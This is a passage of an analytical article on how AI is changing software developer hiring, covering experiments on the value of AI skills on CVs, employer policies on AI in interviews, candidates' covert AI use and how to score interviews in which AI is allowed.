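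Multiplying a candidate's odds by 2.6 increases the chance of winning by a smaller factor. A candidate with a one-in-three chance has odds of 0.5. Multiplying by 2.6 gives odds of 1.3, or a chance of about 57%, which is 1.7 times the original chance. The table converts all the coefficients for software engineers at a disadvantage. The less educated engineers, for example, had an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, while their rivals had a bachelor's.

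| AI skill on the CV | Older engineer: coefficient | Older engineer: odds multiplied by | Less educated engineer: coefficient | Less educated engineer: odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported | 0.97 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| LinkedIn certificate | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Company certificate | 0.74 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| University certificate | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.0 |

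Self-reported skills did at least as well as any certificate in both groups. Of the certificates, LinkedIn's helped evenly matched engineers most and older engineers least. Recruiters have no obvious reason to trust a LinkedIn certificate more from a 32-year-old than from a 60-year-old, so the ranking of certificates is probably mostly noise. The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the study and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, but the results give little support to LinkedIn's courses. They also give engineers who already have AI experience to describe little reason to pay for a certificate.

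It is less clear whether AI skills fully cancel the disadvantage of age. Stephany and colleagues say in the text of their paper that company and university certificates raised older engineers' chances to about 44–50%, but their caption to the matching chart gives 50–55%. Employers still tend to prefer the younger candidate on the first set of figures, but not on the second. The coefficients in the table would raise a 38% chance to about 55–56% if nothing else about the pair changed, which is closer to the caption. However, some of the younger rivals held the Amazon certificate, and the lower range may reflect those harder comparisons.

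### Recruiters who use AI themselves

An applicant's chances also depended on how often the person reading the CV used generative AI. Participants who used it daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills nearly 75% of the time. Those who used it monthly or less chose applicants with AI skills around 50–55% of the time for all three jobs, so the skills made little or no difference.

Stephany and colleagues suggest that employers whose recruiters don't use AI may be undervaluing candidates who do. Recruiters who use AI could equally be overvaluing them, because the experiment didn't measure how well candidates would do the job. The study also didn't randomly assign recruiters to use AI. Those who recruited for technology firms and those who expected AI to transform their industry also favoured candidates with AI skills. Controlling for these differences reduced the coefficient for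 daily use from 1.20 to 0.75, or from about 3.3 times the odds to 2.1 times. Other differences between the recruiters may explain some of the remaining effect.

When an employer has several recruiters, the same CV could pass or fail depending on who reads it. The employer can make this less random by deciding beforehand what counts as evidence of AI skill, such as a project where the applicant explains what an AI agent did and how they checked its work.

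### Applying to real employers

For their correspondence study *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills* (2025), Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 applications in 2021 for entry-level UK jobs in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. They added AI qualifications to about half of the CVs at random and kept everything else the same. Employers in a correspondence study believe that the applicants are real, so inviting one takes up a place that could have gone to someone else.

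AI qualifications had no statistically significant effect on invitations to interview overall. In IT, 5 of the 100 applicants with AI qualifications were invited, compared with 10 of the 100 without. A difference this large would occur about 28% of the time if employers were indifferent to the qualifications. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 2, so the IT results are evidence against a large benefit but establish little else. They also aren't specifically about developers, because Firpo and colleagues avoided jobs that might involve developing AI, including software development. IT is only the closest of their six categories.

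Two categories did show a benefit. In marketing, 24% of applicants with AI qualifications received some kind of positive reply, compared with 12% of those without, and in engineering the figures were 20% and 8%. A blog post on the study, *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), cautions against reading much into these results because six job categories and two measures of success gave twelve chances to find an effect. Even if AI qualifications never mattered, the probability of at least one significant result would be between a quarter and a half, depending on how closely the two measures are correlated.

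It is also possible that employers noticed the qualifications but had mixed feelings about them. Firpo and colleagues showed the CVs to more than 700 people with hiring experience, who saw the AI qualifications as a sign of stronger technical skills but weaker social skills. For an entry-level job that involves working with colleagues or customers, these two impressions could cancel out.

### Why the experiments disagree

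The experiments were four years apart. In early 2021 neither GitHub Copilot nor ChatGPT existed, and few employers outside technology would have had any use for a recruit who knew about AI. By 2025 most developers used AI at work.

The skills were different too. The 2021 CVs mentioned skills such as machine learning and IBM Watson, a set of AI products for businesses. An IT manager might reasonably have thought that someone with those interests would soon leave for a more specialised job. The software engineers' CVs in 2025 listed debugging with an AI assistant, which is useful in almost any programming job. None of the 2021 vacancies explicitly asked for the AI qualifications, whereas a developer who lists AI skills today is often answering an advert that mentions them.

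The third explanation is that people choose differently when the choice is real. A participant on Prolific compares two CVs side by side, with AI skills among the few differences. A real recruiter might have 60 CVs that differ in dozens of ways and spend less than a minute on each. The participant must also choose one candidate from every pair, while the recruiter can reject both.

This last point means that the results differ less than they appear to. A candidate who wins 60% of comparisons with an otherwise identical rival has odds of 1.5. If 7% of applicants for a real job are invited to interview and the same preference applies in full, multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise an applicant's chance from 7% to about 10%. A study with 1,185 applications can reliably detect only differences of around 4 points or more, so it could easily miss that effect. It would probably have detected the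 effect of a LinkedIn certificate, because a preference of 71% would raise the chance from 7% to nearly 16%.

Real employers have responded strongly to AI skills in at least one other experiment. The labour economics institute IZA describes a study in which Nick Drydakis applied for UK jobs with pairs of invented economics graduates. Only one in each pair had taken a module called "AI in Business", which the cover letter highlighted. That applicant was 22.7 percentage points more likely to get an interview. Both this study and the 2021 study used real employers, so the difference in results can't be because real employers are harder to impress than survey participants. The type of qualification may explain it, as the module was part of a degree and linked AI to the work the graduate was applying to do. However, the applicants were economics graduates, so the result may not apply to software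 developers.

A larger study may settle some of this. Cao et al. (2026), in *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, registered plans to send 50,000 applications between February and August 2026 and record the replies. If half the applications mention AI, the study could detect a difference in reply rates of less than one percentage point. The public registration doesn't specify which skills will vary between applications or which jobs they are for.

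None of the completed experiments tests whether employers reward skill with coding agents. The CVs that Stephany and colleagues used come closest, but they combined AI-assisted debugging with building AI applications and training models, and participants could have been responding to any of these. An employer might pay well for someone who can train a model but place little value on experience with Claude Code, as Koll and colleagues' premiums of 9% and 4% would suggest. To separate the two, an experiment would need some CVs that mention only using agents and others that mention only building AI. Listing AI as a skill is also different from admitting that AI helped with a particular piece of code, an admission that can lower other people's opinion of the work.

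### Cover letters and public code

As AI makes it easier to write claims well, employers may give them less weight and look for evidence that is harder to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) observed this in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, a study of Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave many of its users a tool that wrote cover letters. The researchers analysed 5 million letters for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language used for websites, and measured how closely each letter matched the wording of the job description.

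Before the tool arrived, workers who tailored their letters were more likely to hear back. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 51%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers by 79%. Employers could not tell which letters the tool had written, so a well-matched letter no longer showed that the worker had read the job description carefully. The correlation between replies and workers' past reviews on the site rose by 5%, a small shift that can't benefit newcomers with no reviews.

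Many developers also publish code on GitHub, where any employer can read it as evidence of their skill. In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, Shiwei Ye (2025) studied how this public work changed after GitHub Copilot launched in June 2022, using developers who contributed to open-source projects belonging to listed US companies. (Cui's co-author is a different Ye.) Copilot was more useful in some programming languages than others, mainly because its underlying model had been trained on more examples of them. Ye therefore compared the quarter of developers whose usual languages benefited most with everyone else, before and after the launch.

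The developers who stood to gain most from Copilot became 1.16 percentage points more likely to contribute code to a company's projects in any given month. Senior developers accounted for most of this increase, and their coding activity rose by about 9% more than that of juniors, even though most experiments find that AI tools help less experienced workers most. Juniors started more original projects instead. Judging by the stock market's reaction, a project that a company released was worth 14% more if it came from an all-junior team with high exposure to Copilot. Each senior developer in a team of five reduced this gain by about 12 percentage points.

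Ye's explanation is that juniors still have to prove themselves to future employers. Once Copilot could write routine code, writing a lot of it no longer proved much, so juniors turned to work where Copilot helped less. Seniors already had a track record and could use Copilot simply to get more done.

Job changes fit this account. Juniors with high exposure to Copilot became 1.44 percentage points more likely to move to another company in any quarter. Among those who moved, developers with more innovative projects tended to get more senior jobs, while those who had mainly written code tended to get more junior ones. There was no such effect on moves within a company, where the employer already knows how good the developer is. An outside employer has to judge largely by what is public.

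The evidence has some weaknesses. "Junior" developers were those who had been on GitHub for less time than the median developer in the sample, and the average was more than seven years, so many of them would have been well past their first job. Demand for people who could build AI products also rose soon after Copilot's launch, and it too affected some languages more than others. Python, one of the languages where Copilot helped most, is the main language of machine learning, so this demand could have led Python developers to change employers and start unusual projects even without Copilot. It would also explain why they moved between companies rather than within them. Ye argues that no single alternative accounts for all the findings, including the difference between juniors and seniors, but the job moves alone don't rule out this explanation.

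In 2022, a junior developer who built an original app to stand out still had to write most of it, even with Copilot. An agent can now produce a working version in an evening, so an original project is weaker evidence about the developer than it was in Ye's data. Agents also start more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, so a long record of activity shows even less about the account's owner.

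Some public work is still hard to produce with an agent alone. When a project run by other people accepts a developer's changes, its maintainers have checked them, and an employer can read how the developer responded to criticism. A project that has had users for three years shows that somebody kept fixing it. Juniors in Ye's study seemed to value such checks, as they moved from solo projects to ones where other developers could monitor their work. But such a record takes years to build, so new graduates will rarely have one.

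## Deciding whether candidates may use AI in interviews

AI has made CVs, cover letters and public code weaker evidence of ability, so hiring decisions now depend more on interviews. But AI can also answer interview questions. Some employers forbid candidates from using it, some allow it if candidates disclose it, some require it, and some mix AI-free and AI-allowed rounds.

Whether candidates may use AI affects what the interviewer learns. Suppose a candidate has to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge the delivery fee twice. Without AI, the interviewer sees whether the candidate can trace the second charge through unfamiliar code. If AI is allowed, an agent may find the charge within minutes, and the interviewer sees whether the candidate notices that the fix lets customers pay the London delivery fee and then redirect the order to Sydney. Some candidates will do well in one kind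 of interview and badly in the other.

### The case for forbidding AI

Employers that ban AI in interviews usually argue that they want to see the candidate's own reasoning. Even Anthropic, which makes Claude, has candidates do take-home exercises and live interviews without AI unless the company says otherwise, according to its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, last updated in July 2025. Anthropic wants to see how people "think through problems in real time". It previously asked applicants not to use AI in their written applications either. They may now use it to polish a first draft and to prepare for interviews, according to Fortune (2025).

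An employer can want to test candidates without AI even if its own developers use agents all day, because someone who can't follow code without help may not notice when an agent gets it wrong. Employers have published little data on how well unaided coding predicts skill at checking an agent's work, and the question remains open.

A ban can also put candidates on equal terms. If everyone brings their own tools, a candidate who pays for the strongest model has an advantage over one with a free account. *AI Usage Policy for Hiring*, from the mental-health company Two Chairs, bars generative AI from live interviews partly to keep the process consistent. An employer could instead give every candidate the same assistant, though some will have had more practice with it. Google is piloting this approach with its own Gemini model, according to Exponent.

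Amazon's ban is the best known. *Goldman Sachs wants students to stop using ChatGPT in job interviews* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes guidelines that Amazon gave its recruiters in early 2025. The guidelines barred candidates from using generative AI in interviews "unless explicitly permitted", and Amazon could disqualify those who did. Amazon argued that the tools give an unfair advantage and hide what a candidate can do. A spokesperson told GeekWire, a technology news site, that candidates must, when applicable, acknowledge that they won't use unauthorised tools. Goldman Sachs bars ChatGPT and Google searches from its interviews with students, and Fidelity's *AI Guidelines for Candidates* rules out AI in assessments and interviews unless the company specifically instructs candidates to use it.

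Amazon does not appear to have withdrawn its rule for live interviews, but it has redesigned its developer assessments so that candidates work with an AI assistant, as its own engineers do. 1Point3Acres' *Amazon SDE-1 Online Assessment New AI Assistant Coding Format*, a brief report on a site for job seekers, describes a test that combines an ordinary coding question with a bug-fixing round in which the candidate has an assistant. Yet in August 2026 Amazon still asked students and graduates for their own code in *Online assessment prep for SDE roles*, advised them not to copy and paste, and warned that it logs their browser use. The company seems to forbid AI by default and permit it for particular exercises.

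### The case for allowing or requiring AI

The main argument for allowing AI is that an interview should be a work sample, and a coding test without AI no longer resembles how most developers work.

Canva, which makes design software, has required AI in some interviews since 2025. Newton writes in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that the company expects candidates for backend, frontend and machine-learning jobs to use tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude. Almost half of Canva's frontend and backend engineers already used such tools daily, so the old interviews did not show how candidates would perform on the job.

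Canva also doubted that it could enforce a ban. Some candidates were already using AI secretly, and when Canva tested AI tools on its old computer science questions, the tools produced correct solutions in seconds. Canva decided to replace those questions with more complex, ambiguous problems and to watch how candidates used AI on them. Some of its engineers worried that "vibe-coding sessions" would replace a rigorous test, but Newton reports that they changed their minds once they heard that the interviews would still assess technical depth.

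In Canva's pilot, candidates with little AI experience often struggled. Newton thinks they lacked the judgement to guide the AI or to notice its weaker suggestions. They may also have needed only a few weeks of practice, so an employer that requires AI in interviews risks rejecting good developers for lacking a skill they could quickly learn after being hired. Canva reduces this risk by announcing the requirement in advance and advising candidates to practise. Newton says the new interviews predict performance well but gives no figures.

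Letting candidates choose whether to use AI may in effect require them to use it. Shopify allows any tool, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said candidates who go without an AI assistant "usually get creamed by someone who uses one" (interview quoted in Orosz, 2025, *The Pulse #146*). Thawar doesn't want candidates to rely on AI completely, and described engineers who kept prompting the tool to fix an error when they could have changed one character themselves.

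Sonar, which makes code-checking software, allows AI as long as candidates are honest about it. It promises not to penalise anyone who discloses using AI in a take-home exercise, but candidates must be able to explain the code, defend its trade-offs and debug it. The company asks every candidate how they use AI and where they have learned not to trust it. It does not accept tools that feed people answers during a live interview.

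An employer that allows AI doesn't have to work out who wrote each line. It can ask candidates to change the code in front of an interviewer and see whether they understand it. But a candidate can have an AI tool explain the code beforehand, so the interviewer needs to ask for something the candidate could not have prepared. Candidates who suspect that the interviewer will privately mark them down for using AI have a reason not to disclose it.

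Sonar may make an exception and set one very simple problem without AI, to check that candidates can do basic coding. An employer that otherwise allows AI can easily do the same, since a ten-minute exercise is enough to identify someone who can't write a loop.

### Mixing AI-free and AI-allowed rounds

The trading firm Jane Street has gone further in combining interview rounds with and without AI. It announced the change on 2 November 2026 in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*. Most of its engineers use language models every day, but most of its interview rounds will remain traditional coding interviews without them. Since the summer it has been trying out additional rounds with students and graduates who come to its offices. In these rounds, candidates write less code themselves and do more software design, code checking, and code generation with language models.

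Jane Street reasons that code has become easy to produce, so it matters more that developers choose the right thing to build and make sure it works. But it also recognises that not everyone has much experience with language models, and it doesn't think it needs a model to tell whether a candidate has good instincts for building software. A strong developer who has rarely used an agent should therefore have a better chance there than at Canva.

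Interviewing candidates both with and without AI takes more time or gives the employer less evidence about each skill. The employer must also decide in advance how to treat a candidate who does well with AI and badly without it. If it would reject that person, the AI-free round is a minimum standard and can be short. If it would average the scores, it needs enough interviewing of each kind to trust both scores.

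### Dropping the coding interview

One engineering manager at Anthropic has stopped giving coding interviews. Rieseberg (2026) explains in *Hunger beats tenure* that small coding challenges used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on the team. But Claude is now better at them than candidates are, and the team's most effective people do well whether or not they are good at such tests.

The decision covers only Rieseberg's team. Some reports present it as company policy, including Qué!'s *Anthropic deja de pedir programación en las entrevistas* ("Anthropic stops asking for programming in interviews", 2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) notes that candidates for other teams will probably still face a coding interview, and that Anthropic's general rule against AI in live interviews remains in force.

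Rieseberg questions whether writing a small program by hand still matters for the job. If it doesn't, the interview tests the wrong skill even when candidates are honest. Anthropic could stop candidates from secretly using Claude by interviewing them in person, but that wouldn't solve this problem.

The evidence for the second claim is weak, though. The people on the team had presumably passed a coding interview, so Rieseberg could compare only those who did well with those who did very well. Similarly, a basketball coach who found that height made no difference among the players on a professional team would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't matter in recruiting. The team will learn more about how useful the interview was once it has hired some people who would have failed it.

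Rieseberg hasn't settled on a replacement and for now looks through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. This works only if the candidate's choices are still visible in a prototype that an agent may have built. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied to Rieseberg that watching candidates work with agents is more informative.

Another Anthropic team has kept its take-home test and revised it as models improved, according to a January 2026 account by the team's lead, Tristan Hume, cited by TechSpot. Hume made the test harder after Claude Opus 4 outscored most applicants within the time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the strongest applicants, so Hume switched to unusual problems resembling puzzle games, which that model couldn't solve. A test like this needs rewriting whenever a new model catches up, and its problems resemble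 the job less as they become more unusual.

### How common each policy is

There is no reliable count of employers' policies on AI use in interviews. The two most relevant surveys come from companies that sell technical interviews, and both benefit if employers think bans are outdated.

CoderPad's *State of Tech Hiring 2026* (2026) reports that 34% of recruiters and hiring leaders forbid AI in interviews and assessments, 29% allow it with constraints, 17% allow it broadly and 20% decide case by case. More than 650 people took the survey, but many were developers, and CoderPad doesn't give the number of recruiters and hiring leaders. If there were 200, the 34% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points even in a random sample, and there is no sign that the sample was random. CoderPad sells AI-enabled interviews, and its *2026 Product Recap* (2026) calls interviews without AI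 increasingly obsolete.

Karat's *Engineering Interviews in 2026* (2026) is based on 400 engineering leaders in the US, India and China. Karat conducts interviews for employers and promotes a format in which candidates use AI in front of a live interviewer. It found that Chinese companies were nearly twice as likely as American ones to allow AI:

| Practice | US | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold live technical interviews | 79% | 87% |
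| Allow AI in interviews | 38% | 68% |
| Use automated coding tests | 63% | 49% |
| Set take-home projects | 45% | 20% |

Karat recommends the Chinese approach as a model, but the survey doesn't show that Chinese companies hire better developers. These companies may allow AI partly because they rely more on live interviews, where an interviewer can watch how the candidate uses it.

Karat also reports that 62% of organisations prohibit AI in interviews, apparently across all three countries, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If the countries had equal numbers of respondents and every organisation that didn't prohibit AI allowed it, only about 8% of Indian companies could have allowed it. The 62% may be the figure for the US alone, since it and the American 38% add up to exactly 100%.

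Karat's figure is still much higher than CoderPad's 34%. The surveys' different answer options may explain some of the gap. An employer that forbids AI in most rounds but permits it in one could choose "case by case" in CoderPad's survey. Karat also questioned mostly senior executives, who may know less than recruiters about what happens in interviews. Neither survey separates employers that require AI from those that only allow it, or reports how many insist on disclosure.

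Employers have probably become more willing to let candidates use AI. About two years after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 5% of customers of the testing company Woven allowed it, its chief executive, Wes Winler, said in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring*. But many employers are also trying harder to prevent its use. TechSpot cites an October 2026 ZipRecruiter survey of 1,500 employers, in which around 70% had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions. It isn't clear whether that figure covers all the employers surveyed or only those in the information sector.

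### How candidates use AI secretly

In a remote interview, a candidate can type the question into a chatbot on a second screen and read out the answer. Some candidates use voice tools that listen to the interviewer, or programs designed to stay hidden during screen sharing. In a take-home exercise, a candidate can give the whole task to an AI agent.

Interviewers may not notice when a candidate uses AI. The interview-practice company interviewing.io ran 32 interviews in which it told candidates, but not interviewers, that they should use ChatGPT. No interviewer reported anything suspicious, and 81% of the candidates said they had not worried about getting caught. ChatGPT was very good at passing when the question and some solutions were available online. However, nobody had warned the interviewers to look out for AI, and the interviews were audio-only. On a video call, interviewers might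 have seen the candidate reading.

Estimates of how many candidates cheat vary widely. Woven detects AI use by 7% to 25% of candidates in assessments that forbid it. Winler told The Pragmatic Engineer that this is a low estimate because the company must miss some, though the figure would also include any honest candidates accused by mistake. The leaders in Karat's survey guessed that more than half of candidates use AI when told not to. They had no way of counting, and Karat uses their guess to argue that bans are futile.

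Orosz published results from 63 interviewers who work with interviewing.io, most of them at large technology companies. Of the interviewers at those companies, 81% had suspected a candidate of using AI to cheat, and 31% had definitely caught one. The 31% is a share of interviewers, not candidates. If each had interviewed 50 people, catching fewer than one candidate in 100 would be enough to produce that figure.

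### What employers do about it

The most effective measure is to interview people in person. Google's chief executive has said the company wants some in-person interviews to make sure candidates know the fundamentals. Travel is expensive, so Orosz expects even employers that bring back in-person interviews to keep the early rounds remote. In-person interviews are also harder for candidates who live far away or look after children, although that matters less if the job is in an office.

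Employers can monitor remote interviews more closely instead. In 2025 a Meta interviewer reported that the company had begun asking candidates in most interviews to share their whole screen and turn off background filters. Interviewers also had to record whether they suspected cheating and justify any suspicion. Screen sharing makes it harder to use a chatbot in another window, but it doesn't show whether a candidate is using one on a phone.

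Interviewers can ask follow-up questions without any extra equipment, such as what a particular line does, what would happen without it, or how the program would change if a customer could have two addresses. These questions are useful whether or not the candidate cheated, since a developer who doesn't understand the code will struggle to maintain it. They work less well if the candidate can still use an AI tool to answer them.

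Many interviewers have also made their questions harder for AI tools. In the survey that Orosz published, 58% of interviewers at the largest companies had changed the kinds of questions they asked. They altered well-known puzzles, wrote longer descriptions or worded questions to mislead a chatbot. This can backfire if the new questions are harder for people too. As models improve, the changes may make interviews much more difficult for honest candidates with little effect on those who cheat.

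### Why suspicion misfires

Interviewers often look for pauses before an answer, eyes that wander off-screen, and solutions that seem too polished as signs of AI use. Honest candidates also pause to think, look away to concentrate, and give polished answers to questions they have practised. Being watched also makes people nervous, and a nervous person may look much like someone waiting for a chatbot.

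Some of the recommended traps have the same problem. One is to ask a question twice, on the theory that an AI tool will give a different answer the second time, but a thoughtful candidate may also have found a better answer by then. Another is to ask questions too quickly for candidates to type them into a chatbot, which also disadvantages anyone who thinks slowly or is working in a second language.

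Even an accurate check for cheating will flag a fair number of honest candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test and 200 of them cheat. If the check flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest candidates, it flags 180 cheats and 40 honest candidates. About 18% of the 220 people flagged are therefore innocent.

The share of flagged candidates who are innocent depends on how common cheating is. If only 10% of 1,000 candidates cheat, the same check flags 90 cheats and 45 honest candidates, so a third of those flagged are innocent. An interviewer who relies on pauses and eye movements is probably much less accurate. If 20% cheat and the interviewer suspects half of the cheats and 15% of the honest candidates, 120 of the 220 suspects are innocent.

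A second check can clear most of the honest candidates flagged by the first. Suppose the employer asks all 220 flagged candidates follow-up questions, and this check has the same error rates. Then 162 cheats and 2 honest candidates fail both checks, so only about 1% of those who fail are innocent, but the employer clears another 18 cheats. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic, because a candidate whose nerves caused the first suspicion may well stumble over the follow-up questions too.

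Employers have little incentive to avoid wrongly suspecting candidates of using AI. A company with 1,000 applicants for a few jobs can reject 40 honest ones and still fill every post with good people, while the rejected candidates may never learn why. Letting suspected candidates do a similar exercise under supervision would be fairer, and would also let the employer keep good developers it had wrongly suspected.

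### Whether an AI-free test puts people off applying

Strict tests could also cost an employer applicants. Bapna, Funk and Parasurama (2025), in *Coding Test*, registered a field experiment on this. A company advertises a job for a software or mobile developer on LinkedIn, and people who click through to apply first give their contact details. They then see one of two hiring processes, chosen at random:

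- a coding test of about an hour, which candidates take in their own time without AI while software records them and tracks their screen, followed by an interview of about an hour on Zoom
- two recorded Zoom interviews of about an hour each

The main outcome is whether people complete the application by uploading a CV. Bapna and colleagues also plan to compare applicants' gender, experience and quality. The registered end date was 31 May 2026, but the registration, last updated in September 2025, lists no results.

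The design is useful because people are deciding whether to apply for a real job, and both processes take about the same time. But the processes differ in several ways. If fewer people apply under the first, those who don't apply may object to the ban on AI, to the screen tracking, or to taking a coding test at all.

The employer would also need to know who stayed away. Suppose 60 in every 100 people apply when they expect two interviews, but only 50 do when they expect the test. The employer benefits if the missing ten had planned to let an agent do the work, but loses some of its best applicants if they were experienced developers with other offers who didn't want to spend an evening being monitored. The comparison of experience and quality should help distinguish these cases, although a CV won't show who intended to cheat. To isolate the effect of the ban, the experiment would need a third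 group that was shown the same recorded test with AI allowed.

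## Running and scoring an interview in which AI is allowed

An employer that allows AI in an interview needs a task that the AI can't finish alone and a way to distinguish candidates who understand the result from those who merely accept it. Meta, Google and Canva have each chosen a different kind of task.

### Meta's three stages

Before letting job candidates use AI in a coding interview, Meta asked its own employees to volunteer for a mock version, according to 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests*. Since October 2025, the AI-enabled interview has replaced one of the two coding interviews for software engineers and engineering managers. The other still bans AI. Most public information about the new interview comes from people who have taken it, and King has collected their accounts in *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview*. King used to work at Meta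 and co-founded Hello Interview, which sells interview preparation.

The interview lasts 60 minutes. The candidate works in CoderPad, an online code editor, with a chat assistant beside the code. The assistant can read the project's files but can't change them, so the candidate has to type or paste every line. Candidates can switch between several models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. After five or six minutes of explanation, they work through three stages of a single problem:

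- finding and fixing a bug in code they have never seen
- writing the main feature, which takes about 120 lines or more
- making it cope with larger or more awkward data

In one problem, the program must choose words that together contain as many different letters as possible. One data file has many short words and another has fewer but much longer ones, and a method that is fast on one file is slow on the other. Candidates who noticed this and explained the trade-off did well even if they had time to write only one version.

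Interviewers differ on whether candidates may use the assistant to find the bug, but they expect candidates to use it for the main feature. Wahome, another former Meta engineer, reports in *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)* that Meta's preparation material describes AI as optional, with no effect on the outcome. But Wahome thinks candidates who use it well have an advantage because they work faster.

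Meta scores its AI-allowed interview on problem solving, code quality, verification and communication, as it does its AI-free interview. Several candidates received offers without finishing the last stage. One received negative feedback for seeming to "rely heavily on AI".

### Google's code-comprehension interview

Google planned to start a pilot of AI-assisted interviews in the second half of 2026, with some US teams that hire junior and mid-level engineers. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) describes the plan, based on an internal document seen by Business Insider. Candidates would find bugs in an existing codebase and improve its performance, using Google's Gemini. Interviewers would assess "AI fluency", which includes writing prompts, validating the output and debugging.

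Google hasn't said how long the interview lasts. Exponent describes a version without AI in which a candidate for an engineering manager job had 45 minutes to review and repair more than 200 lines of broken code in a Google Doc, without being able to run it. Gemini could probably fix most of the errors in 200 lines within seconds, so the version with AI presumably needs a larger or subtler task.

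Google scores AI fluency separately, so its interviewers have to decide how to score someone who finds the bug by reading the code and never opens Gemini. Meta avoids this problem by using the same criteria with and without AI.

### Canva's open-ended problems

Canva used to ask for well-known exercises such as Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid. Newton says it might now ask for a system to control take-offs and landings at a busy airport. The request leaves out almost everything a developer would need to know, such as the number of runways and what to do when a plane is short of fuel. Candidates use their own AI tools and set up their working environment beforehand. Canva hasn't published the interview's length either.

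Hörnlund, who conducts these interviews, writes in *AI Interview Success* (2025) that the strongest candidates ask about the requirements and sketch a design before writing any code. They then use AI for routine code and unfamiliar libraries, and finish by explaining their decisions and what the program would still need before real use. Interviewers look for good engineering decisions, a thorough understanding of the code, and effective use of AI. Candidates do badly if they show off advanced prompting, rush to add features, or leave the whole problem to the tool. When the interviewer asks a question, candidates should give their own view before consulting the AI.

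Open-ended problems are harder to score consistently. If one candidate builds a runway timetable and another concentrates on emergency landings, the interviewer has to compare two different programs. If candidates are asked to fix a bug in an existing codebase, the employer can work out the right answer in advance.

### A task with a plausible wrong fix

In the earlier example, an online shop charges the delivery fee twice when a customer changes address. Delivery costs £4 within London and £25 to Sydney. The interviewer gives the candidate the program, its tests and a coding agent, and asks them to fix the double charge and add a feature that lets customers combine two orders into one delivery. Of the 60 minutes, 5 are for explaining the task, 25 for the bug, 20 for the feature and 10 for questions.

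Within a few minutes the agent proposes blocking any second delivery charge. The existing tests cover only a move within London, so they all pass. The table shows what the customer would pay in total:

| Address change | Correct fee | Original program | Agent's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London to another London address | £4 | £8 | £4 |
| London to Sydney | £25 | £29 | £4 |
| Sydney to London | £4 | £29 | £25 |

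The program should replace the old fee with the new one. A candidate can find this out by asking what happens when the new address has a higher fee, or by placing one test order to Sydney.

For some candidates, the agent may get the fix right the first time, so the interviewer learns little about whether they would have caught a mistake. To avoid this, the employer can give every candidate a prepared pull request with the wrong fix in it and tell them an agent wrote it, so that everyone faces the same mistake whichever model they use. The interviewer can still see how candidates direct an agent when they build the feature.

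### Scoring two candidates

The interviewer rates each of five skills from 1 to 5. The weights here are illustrative. Checking has the largest weight because code review became the bottleneck at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

| Skill | Weight | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | 20% | Starts from the bug report and asks nothing | Establishes what customers should pay in each case |
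| Directing the tool | 15% | Tells the agent to "fix it" | Gives it a limited task, the relevant files and the expected result |
| Checking its output | 30% | Accepts the code once the tests pass | Tries cases the tests leave out and rejects the wrong fix |
| Debugging | 20% | Pastes errors back until they disappear | Finds the cause and confirms it |
| Explaining the result | 15% | Can't predict what the program will do | Predicts it correctly and points out remaining weaknesses |

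Ana accepts the wrong fix as soon as the tests pass, gives the agent clear instructions for the feature and finishes both parts ten minutes early. When the interviewer asks what a customer pays after redirecting an order from London to Sydney, Ana answers £25, but the program charges £4.

Ben asks at the start whether the fee should depend on the final address. A test order to Sydney comes to £4, so Ben rejects the fix, corrects the program and adds tests for the missing cases. This takes most of the hour, and the feature is only half finished at the end.

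| Skill | Weight | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Directing the tool | 15% | 4 | 3 |
| Checking its output | 30% | 1 | 5 |
| Debugging | 20% | 3 | 4 |
| Explaining the result | 15% | 2 | 4 |
| **Weighted score** | | **2.20** | **4.15** |

The exact weights matter little in this case. With equal weights, Ana would score 2.4 and Ben 4.0. If the employer also scored how much each candidate finished, and gave Ana 5 and Ben 3, that score would need about half the total weight for Ana to come out ahead. An employer that looked only at the number of finished features would choose Ana.

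Handbook DSA's *Meta's AI round*, a guide for candidates, describes a similar five-point scale from CoderPad for how much a candidate controls the AI. Candidates who only react to the AI score lowest, and those who reject its wrong suggestions score highest. The guide concludes that someone who never rejects a suggestion should score at the bottom, even if every suggestion was correct. That would be unfair to a candidate whose assistant made no mistakes, which is another reason to give everyone the same wrong fix.

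Luck still matters a good deal when the task contains only one mistake. If a careful developer notices any given mistake 70% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time, only the careful developer finds it in 49% of comparisons, only the careless one does in 9%, and they tie in the rest. With three unrelated mistakes, the careful developer finds more in 74% of comparisons and fewer in 7%. Several small mistakes are therefore better than one large one, if they fit in the hour.

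Two interviewers can also score the same session separately before they discuss it. Romaniuk cites research suggesting that employers make more consistent decisions if they split the judgement into parts, agree on standards beforehand and combine independent ratings.

### How much a better interview improves hiring

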